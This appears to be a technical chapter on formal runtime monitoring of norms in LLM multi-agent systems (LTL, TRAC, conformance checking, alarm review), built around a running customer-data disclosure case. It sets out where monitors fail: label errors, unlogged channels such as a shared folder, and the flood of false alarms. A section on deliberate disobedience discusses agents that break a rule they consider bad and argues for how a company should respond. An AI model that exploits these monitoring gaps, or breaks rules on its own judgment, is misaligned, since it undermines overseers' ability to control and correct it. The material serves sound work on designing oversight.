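Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes which traces comply with a rule. A formula combines basic facts, such as "the mailer sends record r", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators for time. A component called the labeller determines which basic facts hold at each step. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use these four operators, written here with letters:

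| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G p | Always | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | Eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | Next | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | Until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |

The company's rules then become:

- **Consent rule:** G (sent(r) → consent(r)), for every record r.
- **Review rule:** ¬approve(i, f) W open(i, f), for every reviewer i and file f.
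- **Reporting rule:** G ((sent(r) ∧ ¬consent(r)) → F≤72h report(r)), for every record r.

The consent formula answers the question about late consent: consent has to hold at the step when the record leaves.

The W in the review rule means "weak until", which is like U except that the second event need not happen. With U, a reviewer who ignored the request would break the rule by never opening the file.

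The reporting rule needs a time bound because LTL counts steps, and the next step may come a second or a week later. F≤72h means "within 72 hours" and comes from metric temporal logic, an extension of LTL that uses timestamps.

Basic LTL also cannot express the phrase "for every record". *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) handles such phrases by collecting the relevant values from the trace, substituting each one into the formula and checking each resulting formula separately.

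LTL was designed for infinite sequences, but a monitor has only the steps so far. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A formula is satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, violated if none does, and otherwise undecided. The consent formula is undecided until event 7 and violated from then on. It could never have been satisfied while the agents were still running, because the next message might contain a record without consent. The review formula for the first reviewer would be satisfied as soon as that reviewer opened the file. If the reporting rule had plain F instead of F≤72h, no finite trace could violate it, which is the point about obligations without deadlines in logical form. Elkoussy and Perez check rules of this kind, such as one requiring a citation after every search, only once the run has ended.

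LTL also assumes a single sequence of steps. This doesn't affect the review rule, which concerns the order of one reviewer's own actions. A rule such as "both approvals come before the mailing" is riskier, because if an approval and the mailing are concurrent, the verdict depends on which one happens to appear first in the log. Such a rule should require that the mailer has received both approvals before mailing.

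### Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) uses an invented privacy act to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for real legal norms. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses a collector who destroys the information before accessing it. It also forbids collecting medical information without permission to collect personal information. A firm without a court order collects both kinds and destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the firm for collecting the personal information but does not amount to permission, so collecting the medical information was a violation. In Governatori's LTL version of the act, however, the firm complies with every rule.

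Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. Governatori had written "permitted" as "will eventually happen", which means something else entirely. They describe the violating traces with an ordinary LTL formula:

F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Here C stands for a court order, D for collecting medical information, A for collecting personal information, and B for destroying that personal information. A trace is a violation if at some point the firm has no court order and either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The firm's trace meets this condition.

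LTL can pick out the violating traces, as Alechina and colleagues say, but before writing the formula, someone had to work out that a court order also permits the collection of medical information and that destroying data does not permit it. Defeasible deontic logic is designed to do this reasoning. A defeasible rule holds unless there is a reason against it, and a priority order determines which of two conflicting rules applies. If a court could order the company to disclose customer records, the company would add a rule permitting such disclosures and rank it above the consent rule. In LTL, someone would have to rewrite the consent formula. Fornara and colleagues also keep exceptions, such as free entry to Milan's restricted zone for ambulances, separate from the original norm, because agents may be relying on that norm while someone edits it.

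Duties that arise only after a breach are called contrary-to-duty obligations. Standard deontic logic, the earliest formal system for obligations, handles them badly. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a version of the classic example, Chisholm's paradox. A manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. She does not review it. In standard deontic logic, the first two rules imply that she ought to submit the budget, but the third rule and her failure to review it imply that she ought not to. The 2025 logic requires duties to be consistent with the known facts, so once she fails to review the budget, the duty to submit it no longer follows.

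The reporting rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation because a breach of the consent rule triggers it. The LTL version causes no paradox because the breach and the report happen at different times. Unlike destroying the data in Governatori's act, reporting doesn't excuse the original breach, so a company that reports the disclosure on Tuesday has complied with the reporting rule but has still broken the consent rule.

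The event calculus, another logic, tracks which duties are in force at any moment. It represents a duty as a fluent, a fact that one event starts and another ends. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), for example, an obligation starts when an agent performs the triggering action and ends when the agent complies with it or violates it. Event 7 would start the duty to report, and on Tuesday the company could check that this duty was still open, with two days left.

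### Types of violation and their witnesses

Violations differ in the evidence they require:

| Type | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One forbidden act | Sending a record without consent | The act and the fact that made it forbidden |
| Wrong order | Approving a file before opening it | The act and a complete log of what the agent did before it |
| Omission by a deadline | No report within 72 hours | The trigger, the time and a complete log of the period |
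| Total across agents | Joint spending above a daily limit | Enough of the individual acts to exceed the limit |

The witness for the consent rule consists of events 2 and 7, the warning and the mailing.

For the review rule, the witness has to show that the reviewer did not open the file before approving it. The first reviewer's approval in event 5 does not show this on its own, so the witness must also include that reviewer's log from the file's creation to the approval, and some assurance that the log is complete, such as PeerReview's chained hashes. Event 6 and the second reviewer's log form a separate witness for a separate violation.

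The witness for the reporting rule includes events 2 and 7, because they show there was something to report. It also needs a timestamp after 14:10 on Thursday and complete logs of every channel that could have carried a report.

Alamdari and colleagues' program, TRAC, produces witnesses automatically. After each step it rewrites the formula to express what the rest of the trace must satisfy, and it saves the steps at which the formula changed. For the consent rule, only event 7 changes the formula, so TRAC would save event 7 with the label "no consent" and leave out event 2. That record is enough if the label is correct, but anyone who doubts the label will ask for event 2. A witness meant for outsiders should therefore include the evidence for its labels.

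A violation can also have several witnesses. Suppose four agents share a daily limit of $250 and each makes one purchase of $90. Any three purchases are enough to show that the agents exceeded the limit, so there are four minimal witnesses. Each leaves out a different agent, so being absent from one witness doesn't clear an agent of responsibility. LTL cannot add up amounts, so the labeller has to keep a running total and supply "the total exceeds $250" as a basic fact.

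### A rule addressed to nobody in particular

The reporting rule requires a report to be sent but does not specify who must send it. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos note in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations* that a group norm may bind the group as a whole, each member or only some members. If the rule bound each of the five agents, the company would receive five reports. If a report from any one of them were enough, each agent could wait for another to act.

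The formula for the reporting rule mentions no agent, so a monitor can establish that the violation happened under any of these readings, but it cannot identify which agent owed the report. *Reasoning with group norms in software agent organisations* distinguishes the agents that a norm addresses, those that act on it and those responsible for making sure the group complies. The company could address the rule to all five agents, have the mailer send the report and make the coordinator responsible for seeing that it goes out. The company has to assign these roles before the breach, since an agent can hardly be at fault for failing in a role that nobody had given it.

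### An order to break a rule

Suppose the mailer has a standing duty to carry out the coordinator's orders. Event 3 then requires it to send the list, but the consent rule forbids sending 400 of the records. If neither rule has priority, the mailer violates one of them whatever it does. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) describes the same problem in logical terms: applying default rules in different orders can lead to contradictory conclusions, and explicitly ranking the rules avoids this.

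The company should rank the consent rule higher. The mailer then has no duty to send the 400 records, and sending them is a violation despite the order. In a comparable case from Slavkovik and colleagues, a robot guide dog refuses its user's command to cross the street because a car is running a red light. They treat the refusal as a justified exception to the dog's duty to obey.

Unlike the dog, the mailer had no sign from the order that anything was wrong. Ignorance may excuse it, but the company can still ask whether the mailer should have checked. Under these rules, the coordinator did not commit a violation by giving the order, which seems wrong. A separate rule against ordering forbidden acts would fix that.

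### Deliberate disobedience

An agent may break a rule on purpose because it considers the rule bad. Suppose the partner firm is recalling a dangerous product and needs all 5,000 addresses, but the consent rule has no exception for emergencies. The mailer sends the list and openly records that it broke the rule.

How the company should respond depends, according to Slavkovik and colleagues, on the reasons the mailer offers:

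- If it argues that this emergency justified the breach, and the evidence and the company's policy support the argument, the company waives the sanction.
- If it argues that the rule should change and accepts the sanction, this is civil disobedience. The company applies the sanction and also records the protest for whoever reviews the rules.
- If it gives no reasons and seems to want the sanction, it is trolling. The company applies the sanction and ignores the case when it revises the rules.

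Any other deliberate breach is plain disobedience. All of these cases violate the consent formula, because it refers only to what the mailer sent. A monitor can therefore detect the violation without knowing the motive.

Using the scheme to choose a response is riskier, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. Slavkovik and colleagues accept a reason only if it is relevant, fits the agent's account and does not conflict with reliable evidence. A reason that the mailer logged before sending the list should probably carry more weight than one it gave afterwards. Slavkovik and colleagues have not implemented the scheme, and they acknowledge that it assumes an infallible institution and gives agents no way to contest its decisions.

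### Open texture

Lawyers may object that legal language is too open-textured for formulas, meaning that no definition settles in advance every case to which a word applies. For example, it may be unclear whether a customer consented by leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged, or whether a disclosure is wrongful if the partner firm already had the same addresses. Yet in the formula for the consent rule, "consent(r)" can only be true or false.

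The usual approach is to leave such questions to the labeller, which can be a classifier, a language model or a person. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, a customer-service agent must warmly greet the customer and give its identification number before discussing anything else. The labeller decides whether the greeting was warm, and the formula checks only whether it came first. If a court rules that pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, the company changes how it labels consent and keeps the formula.

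This reply works for vague words, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC never wrongly reports a violation if the labeller makes no mistakes. A borderline label should go to a person, along with the part of the trace it depends on.

The reply is weaker when the problem is a rule's structure. Kaewsawee et al. (2026), in *PolicyKG*, discuss whether real institutional policies fit into first-order logic with added operators for obligation and permission. First-order logic can refer to every record or every reviewer but not to every rule, so a clause such as "comply with all applicable policies" may not fit unless someone lists the policies. Unforeseen exceptions are even harder to handle. In the recall case, no label for "consent" would make the mailing lawful, and the people who can change the rule should decide whether to allow an exception.

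## Detecting violations in a log

Runtime verification checks a system's behavior against a formal rule, one event at a time. After each event, the monitor returns one of three verdicts: violated, satisfied or undecided. The verdict depends on every possible continuation of the trace, and the monitor cannot try them all because there are infinitely many. TRAC, the program by Alamdari and colleagues, instead uses a shortcut called progression.

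### Progression

Progression takes a formula and the facts that hold at the current step, and returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. A basic fact turns into True or False, depending on whether it holds now. The operators for time split into a part about the present and a part about the future. In this table, φ′ stands for the result of rewriting φ with the current facts:

| Formula | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
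|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| F φ (eventually) | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| X φ (next) | φ |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

The verdict is "violated" if the whole formula simplifies to False, "satisfied" if it simplifies to True, and undecided otherwise.

Take one customer, r, among the 400 who had not consented. The consent rule for this customer is G (sent(r) → consent(r)), and the monitor works through the log like this:

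1. At event 1 nobody sends anything, so sent(r) is False. An "if … then" statement with a false condition is true, so the part about the present is True. What remains is True ∧ G (sent(r) → consent(r)), which is the original formula.
2. At event 2 the data agent warns that r has not consented. The formula doesn't change, because the rule only concerns records that leave the company.
3. Events 3 to 6 don't change it either. Ordering or approving a mailing doesn't send anything.
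4. At event 7 sent(r) is True and consent(r) is False, so the part about the present is False. False ∧ anything is False, and the verdict is "violated".

For the 4,600 customers who consented, both facts are true at event 7, so the formula does not change and the verdict remains undecided.

The monitor can discard earlier events because the current formula contains everything about the past that matters to the rule, but the labeller has to keep them, since it needs the warning in event 2 to label consent(r) correctly at event 7.

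Progression sometimes misses a verdict because it doesn't check whether any continuation of the log could satisfy the remaining formula. Suppose one rule requires the mailer to send a report eventually and another forbids it from ever sending one. No continuation can comply with both. Yet the formula F report ∧ G ¬report stays the same at every step without a report, so the verdict stays "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite an argument that such formulas seldom occur in real specifications.

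### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

Suppose the company had written the reporting rule without the 72 hours, as G (breach → F report), where "breach" means sending a record without consent. At event 7 there is a breach and no report. F report becomes False ∨ F report, which is F report again, so the rest of the trace must satisfy:

F report ∧ G (breach → F report)

This formula stays the same however long the log continues without a report. It can never reduce to False, because the report could still be sent at the next step. Sending the report would remove the first half, but the second half would remain because the mailer could disclose more records later. The verdict is therefore "undecided" on every finite log, so monitoring the rule in this form is pointless.

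When a formula has a time limit, the monitor also subtracts the elapsed time from that limit. F≤72h report at 14:10 on Monday becomes F≤48h report at 14:10 on Tuesday if no report has been logged. If there is still none by 14:10 on Thursday, the next event makes the formula False.

### TRAC and the model judges

A company could skip the formulas and ask a language model whether a log contains rule violations. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this approach. It used 80 generated stories about a family at home, each with 6 to 30 events, and ten household norms, such as not entering an occupied bathroom. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 86% of the time, but it missed about half of the violations. Its errors imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations,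 so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%. The three models tested also did worse on obligations (68% on average) than on prohibitions (82%). These models are long obsolete, and the study is now mainly useful as an example of how a model can have high accuracy but detect violations poorly.

TRAC uses a language model to label each step and progression to check the order. Its soundness theorem rules out false reports of both satisfaction and violations. Both guarantees require a labeller that never assigns a wrong fact or omits a relevant one.

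If the coordinator had written "all customers have agreed" and the labeller had accepted this as consent, TRAC would have missed the violation. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) warns about this kind of label because a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval.

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with model judges in three simulated environments:

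- **Trucks:** a logistics puzzle from a planning competition, in which agents deliver 20 packages. One rule is to deliver package 2 before package 1.
- **TextWorld:** a text game in which agents cook a meal. After taking an item, they must examine it at the next step.
- **ScienceWorld:** a text-based laboratory in which agents use a thermometer. After opening a door, they must go through it at the next step.

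Several language models acted as the agents and sometimes broke the rules they had received. The judges read the logs and the rules in plain English. Some judges also got examples, and some got the correct labels for every step. The score was F1 averaged over 40 runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations reported).

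TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments, and small models used as labellers outscored the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that they identified individual facts correctly but failed to track the order of events.

The labellers were 98% to 99% accurate in ScienceWorld and 87% to 99% in TextWorld, but only 77% to 79% in Trucks, where large models did no better than small ones. Because the labellers made errors in all three domains, the soundness theorem did not strictly apply to any of these results.

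The comparison also favours TRAC in one respect, because Alamdari and colleagues computed the correct answers by running TRAC with perfect labels. They used a version that restarts the formula after each verdict to count repeated violations. Consider the rule that a truck may load package 1 at most once. If the labels record each loading as an event, the second loading is a violation and the formula restarts, so the third loading counts as a first loading. The judges were not told about restarts, and were instructed to treat every action as done, even one that broke a rule. A judge that flagged the third loading would therefore be marked wrong, even though that loading breaks the rule as stated in plain English.

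### Long gaps and many rules

A second set of tests avoids this problem because the only task is to decide whether a complete trace satisfies a rule. Each step described random objects, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. The simple rule required event A to happen and event B to happen at a later step. The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

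Alamdari and colleagues varied the gap between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. The strongest models stayed accurate on the simple rule but declined on the complex one. The same happened when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and when each step described more objects. Stating the rule more precisely or adding the formula did not reliably help.

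In the customer-list case, only four events separate the warning from the mailing, so a good model would probably connect them. In a real log, thousands of tool calls might separate them. But the models in these tests had no tools, and a model that could write a short script to search for A and B would work much as TRAC does. The tests therefore give good reason to check the order of events with ordinary code, whether a person or a model writes it, but little reason to rule out language models as monitors.

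### Prediction and intervention

TRAC can also try to stop violations before they happen. Its predictive version samples several possible sequences of the agent's next three steps and runs each through the monitor. The estimated risk is the share of samples that end in a violation, so it would be 90% if the mailer sent the list in nine of ten samples.

When the risk exceeds a threshold, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

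- **Resampling:** it generates five outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Prompting:** it adds the rule at risk to the agent's prompt, translated from the remaining formula into plain English.
- **Substitution:** it uses the output of a second model that has instructions to follow the rules but no instructions to complete the task.

In 40 runs per method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, and the agents did their tasks about as well as before. Because the method relies on samples, it lowers the risk without removing it.

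*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a stricter system that applies the rules while the model is generating its action, and reports 100% conformance on several benchmarks. That figure covers only written rules, so a missing rule or a wrong fact could still let a harmful action through.

Ferrando sets out what a blocking monitor needs in order to guarantee prevention. Applied to the mailer, the conditions are:

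1. Every outgoing message passes through the monitored gateway.
2. The gateway handles messages one at a time, so that each decision takes account of all earlier mailings.
3. It rejects every message that would break the rule.
4. A rejected message stays unsent, and so does any message on which the monitor fails to return a verdict.

If the mailer can also reach the partner firm through a shared folder, the first condition fails.

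If the gateway refuses event 7, the attempt still belongs in the audit log, even though no customer records have left. But a monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation and blocks everything after a violation will also refuse a corrected list with only the 4,600 consenting customers. Ferrando solves this with a gate that checks whether the current request is acceptable given what has actually happened, and a separate audit monitor that records the attempt.

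Restarting the monitor is an alternative, but it erases history needed for later decisions. In the restarting version of TRAC, for example, the review rule's formula, ¬approve W open, is satisfied when a reviewer opens the file, and then it starts again. If the reviewer then approves the file, the new formula has no record of the opening, so the reviewer appears to have broken the rule despite following it. The company can avoid this by defining a fact, "has opened the file", that stays true once the reviewer opens the file, and requiring it at every approval.

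### Actions the monitor cannot see

A log that omits some actions may still contain enough evidence to reconstruct them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) illustrates this with three robots that move between six offices, labelled a to f. Every robot moves at every step, and none may enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

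The robots start in offices a, d and e. At the first step, the cameras show only robot 1 moving from a to the empty office b, so an ordinary monitor detects no violation. At the next step, a camera shows robot 3 leaving office a. Robot 3 started in e, so its unseen first move must have been from e to a, which robot 1 occupied at the time. Criado and Such call this an identified violation. Robot 2 could only have gone from d to a or e, and both were occupied. The monitor can't determine which office robot 2 entered, but either move would have broken the rule, so this is a discovered violation.

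When the evidence fits both compliance and violation, the verdict is "unknown". For example, the monitor can't confirm that an unseen agent complied, because the agent may have done something forbidden.

Searching every combination of unseen moves takes exponential time, so Criado and Such also developed a faster approximation. In simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, these were the shares of violations detected:

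| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | With approximate reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

Detecting a violation this way doesn't show who is at fault. Robot 2 had no lawful move, and Criado and Such note that such cases can reveal a badly designed norm.

The company could use similar reasoning if its log omitted file openings but its file store recorded downloads. If a reviewer can only open a file after downloading it, an approval without a download breaks the review rule. It is riskier to infer that a reviewer did open the file. An approval that mentions "5,000 records" doesn't prove it, because a language model can copy the number from another message or make it up.

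Reconstruction can't help when a compliant trace and a violating one look the same to the monitor. Ferrando points out that leaving out events can also distort timing. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events, filtering out routine messages can make an old approval look recent.

### Agents that monitor one another

A single monitor that reads everything can become a bottleneck, so some designs move the checks into the agents. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's software evaluates a condition before choosing the next step. The condition can refer to another agent's latest event and to variables stored there if a chain of messages connects that event to the present.

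This could have prevented the disclosure if the data agent had stored the number of records without consent as a variable at event 2. A chain of messages leads from event 2 through the coordinator's order to the mailer, so the mailer's software could have read the number 400 even though the coordinator left the warning out of its text. The value has to travel with the messages automatically, without the coordinator's model rewriting it.

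Agents with different owners also need a reason to check on one another. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose paying them in scrip, a currency that is valid only inside the system. In their example, agents post content on a website where some posts break the rules:

1. An agent pays one token to post.
2. Agents with fewer than a set number of tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one at random.
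3. If the post is good, it appears and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post is bad, the system discards it and the checker receives 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that are bad.

If one post in five is bad, finding a bad post pays five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, which is the price of posting. The tokens come from other agents, so their total number stays constant. Agents would not volunteer to check posts if too many tokens were in circulation, and they could not afford to post if there were too few.

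Alechina and colleagues prove that enforcement can be perfect when violations are accidental. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which some agent checks each post and no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently.

Perfect enforcement is impossible if agents break the rules on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then have nothing to find and would stop looking, and bad posts would become worthwhile again. The system can still hold violations at whatever low rate its designer chooses by adjusting how often it checks posts. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ if it gets through. If the system checks a share 1 − 1/κ of posts, a bad post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth κ × 1/κ = 1 on average, the same as a good post. To hold violations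 at 1%, the reward for finding one has to be 100 tokens. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to what the theory predicted.

The scheme assumes that a checker can easily prove a violation, and requiring this proof protects it against the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed. A missing warning in a prose message is harder to prove than a copyrighted image. The scheme also assumes that agents want tokens and plan ahead to get them, which may not be true of language models. But it does reveal a weakness in the customer-list case, where the reviewers gained nothing by finding a problem.

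### Comparing a log with a process model

Businesses were checking event logs long before they used language-model agents. Conformance checking, a branch of process mining, compares each trace with a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) distinguishes three main types of technique. Rule-based techniques check the trace against individual rules, much as TRAC does. Token replay moves markers through a diagram of the process as the events occur and counts the places where a marker is missing or left over. Alignment finds the permitted sequence closest to the trace and lists the differences.

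Suppose the intended process is to request the list, retrieve it, remove records that lack consent, open the file, approve it and send it. With one reviewer, the trace contains only the request, the retrieval, the approval and the mailing. Alignment would identify removing the records and opening the file as the missing steps. This is more useful to the company than "violated" because it shows what should have happened.

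The techniques also measure fitness, the degree to which a trace conforms. One common formula divides the number of differences by the combined length of the trace and the permitted sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, a high score even though the trace records the disclosure of 400 people's data. A company should therefore not use average fitness to decide whether it is complying with the law.

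A process model lists what agents may do, whereas a rule such as the consent rule prohibits certain actions and allows everything else. Language-model agents often choose their own steps, so a strict process model would flag many harmless deviations. Elkoussy and Perez adapt conformance checking to such agents by treating tool calls as events. In their example, two agents give the same answer to a question about code, one after searching and reading the files and the other without looking at anything. A check on the answer alone would pass both agents, just as a check on the two approvals would pass the reviewers.

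### False alarms on recorded runs

Even an exact monitor performs badly when the log lacks the facts its rules depend on. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran an existing temporal-logic monitor, MonPoly, on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections of attacks on agents. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting, paying or sending data externally.

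The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of those in STAC, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so the logic did not cause the errors. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so every risky action looked unapproved. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also move money, the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

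In AgentDojo, the alarm came before the final harmful action in only 52.4% of successful attacks, and not until that action in another 17.7%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these general rules are suitable for choosing cases for human review but not for blocking actions automatically.

### Rare violations and human review

A much lower rate of false alarms can still overwhelm reviewers when violations are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a company's 100,000 interactions is a violation, and that its monitor catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest:

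| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No violation | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or 8.3%, are real. The same monitor's alarms would be real 98.9% of the time on a test set in which half the cases are violations. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid F1 because it depends on how common violations are in the test set, and instead measure how many violations a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. The F1 scores for TRAC and the model judges are likewise a poor guide to how many of their alarms would be real in an ordinary office.

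A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three recent models could tell when an agent's decision warranted disclosure. Given raw inputs, the models raised false alarms in 22% to 88% of the cases that didn't warrant disclosure. The paper's method cut the rates of one model, GLM-5.3, to between 12% and 16%. This task differs from checking a rule, but at a 12% rate the company would get about 12,000 false alarms.

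The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per event or per interaction. If a monitor raised false alarms on 1% of events and its errors were independent, nearly 7% of harmless interactions with seven events each would trigger at least one alarm. In practice, errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer interactions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a data-leak detector whose false alarms affected 59% of episodes, compared with the 69% expected if they had been independent. Only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks.

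At ten minutes per alarm, the company's 1,089 alarms would take about 180 hours to review, or two hours for each real violation. Pramod and colleagues start from the number of alarms that reviewers can handle and adjust the monitor's threshold to fit it. If the company can review only 200 alarms and still wants to catch 90 violations, at most 110 of the alarms can be false, which is a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%.

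A second check can reduce the reviewers' workload. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, but the system would miss nine more violations. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, which is doubtful if two similar models read the same log. Looking up each record's consent flag would be a better second check, because it relies on different evidence and would raise almost no false alarms if the database is correct.

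Monitors at AI companies already raise far more alarms than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50 of them after automated filtering and summarising. Other AI systems therefore make most of the decisions about which alarms deserve attention.

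Human review can also be too slow to prevent harm. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A mailing takes seconds, so the company would have to hold suspicious messages until someone read them. Holding all 1,089 flagged interactions would delay 999 lawful ones, a delay that is tolerable for an hour but perhaps not for a day.

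An alarm is weak evidence against any agent until someone has reviewed it. In the example, more than nine in ten alarms are false, so a company that automatically suspended every flagged agent would mostly suspend agents that had done nothing wrong.

Reviewing alarms also can't reveal the ten violations that the monitor missed. These are among 98,911 interactions without an alarm, so a reviewer picking at random would have to read nearly 10,000 to expect to find one. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known violations and counting how many get past both the monitor and the reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray operators' screens. Pistillo and colleagues found that outside testers had already planted violations to test AI companies' monitors, but nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review the alarms.

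## Violations spread across several agents

Alarms are hardest to review when no single agent did anything that looks wrong. A monitor that keeps a running total can catch the three $90 purchases and the growing insurance losses that Kurady and colleagues describe. Their other examples are harder to catch because the evidence changes as it moves from agent to agent.

### Judgment calls and summaries

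Suppose an insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions. One agent finds four: an expired certificate, a mismatch between two addresses, an unclassified past loss and a doubtful floor area. Three other agents then process the file:

1. One decides that both addresses belong to the same property, which leaves three exceptions.
2. One decides that the past loss duplicates a known claim, which leaves two.
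3. One decides that the error in the floor area is too small to matter, which leaves one.

The agent that routes applications escalates when it counts at least three exceptions. There were four, but three decisions each lowered the count by one, so it counts one and doesn't escalate. Any one of these decisions alone would have left enough exceptions for escalation. Whichever decision comes second takes the count below three, so blaming the agent that made it would make responsibility depend on the order of the decisions.

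Kurady and colleagues count this as a violation only if the agents made judgment calls that could reasonably have gone another way. If the two addresses were in fact one property and the loss was a duplicate, there were only two exceptions, and the policy never required escalation. A monitor therefore has to decide what counts as an exception before it can recount them. If a language model does the recount, it may make the same judgment calls as the agents it is checking and report no violation.

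Summaries can cause a similar problem. In another insurance example, an application contains five facts that together call for a referral. Three agents summarise the file in turn, and the human reviewer sees only one of the five facts. One summary keeps a past loss of $180,000 but drops the words "under investigation". Each summary is faithful to the one before it, so a checker that compares consecutive versions finds no fault.

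In the customer-list case, the coordinator dropped the whole warning in one step, so comparing event 2 with event 3 reveals the omission. If several agents had gradually weakened "400 records lack consent" to "some records need attention" and then to "records reviewed", each step might have passed the comparison.

The right repair depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| An amount changes after the check | Repeat the check just before the final action |
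| Nobody adds up the total | Keep a running total and check it against the limit |
| Judgment calls shrink a count | Recount from the original evidence |
| Summaries lose facts | Decide again from the original documents |

The last repair can take nearly as much work as making the decision without any agents. Recounting also fails if an agent deletes what it discards, and a running total fails if one customer appears under two names. Kurady and colleagues report no experiment, so their examples show that such violations are possible but not how common they are.

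### Rules about overall results

Some rules apply only to the combined result of many decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has shorter credit histories, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

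adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures the agent's caution. Suppose λ is 1, the agent approves adjusted scores of 600 or more, and the uncertainty is 10 for long histories and 40 for short ones. Applicants with long histories then need an estimate of 610, and those with short histories need 640. The check on each agent tests only whether applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision. Every agent passes, yet the two groups' approval rates differ, and the lender may exceed a legal or internal limit on that difference.

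The example proves that a system can pass such checks and still produce an unfair result overall. It doesn't show that using several agents causes the problem, since a single agent with the same formula would produce the same gap. The gap is hard to monitor because no single trace is enough to reveal it, so the monitor has to compare approval rates across many traces.

### Labels that travel with the data

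Rewording can remove the only sign that information is restricted. In one of Wu and Gong's examples, a note about fixing a bug in Project Titan's authentication becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites, so a search for the project's secret name finds nothing.

Their remedy is a signed label that software attaches to the data at its source and copies to everything derived from it. Before the marketing agent sends its email, its software queries the research department's software about whether the labelled data may leave the company, and receives only a yes or no. Such a label, like the stored variable in Bollig's system, would have reached the mailer in the customer-list case whatever the coordinator wrote.

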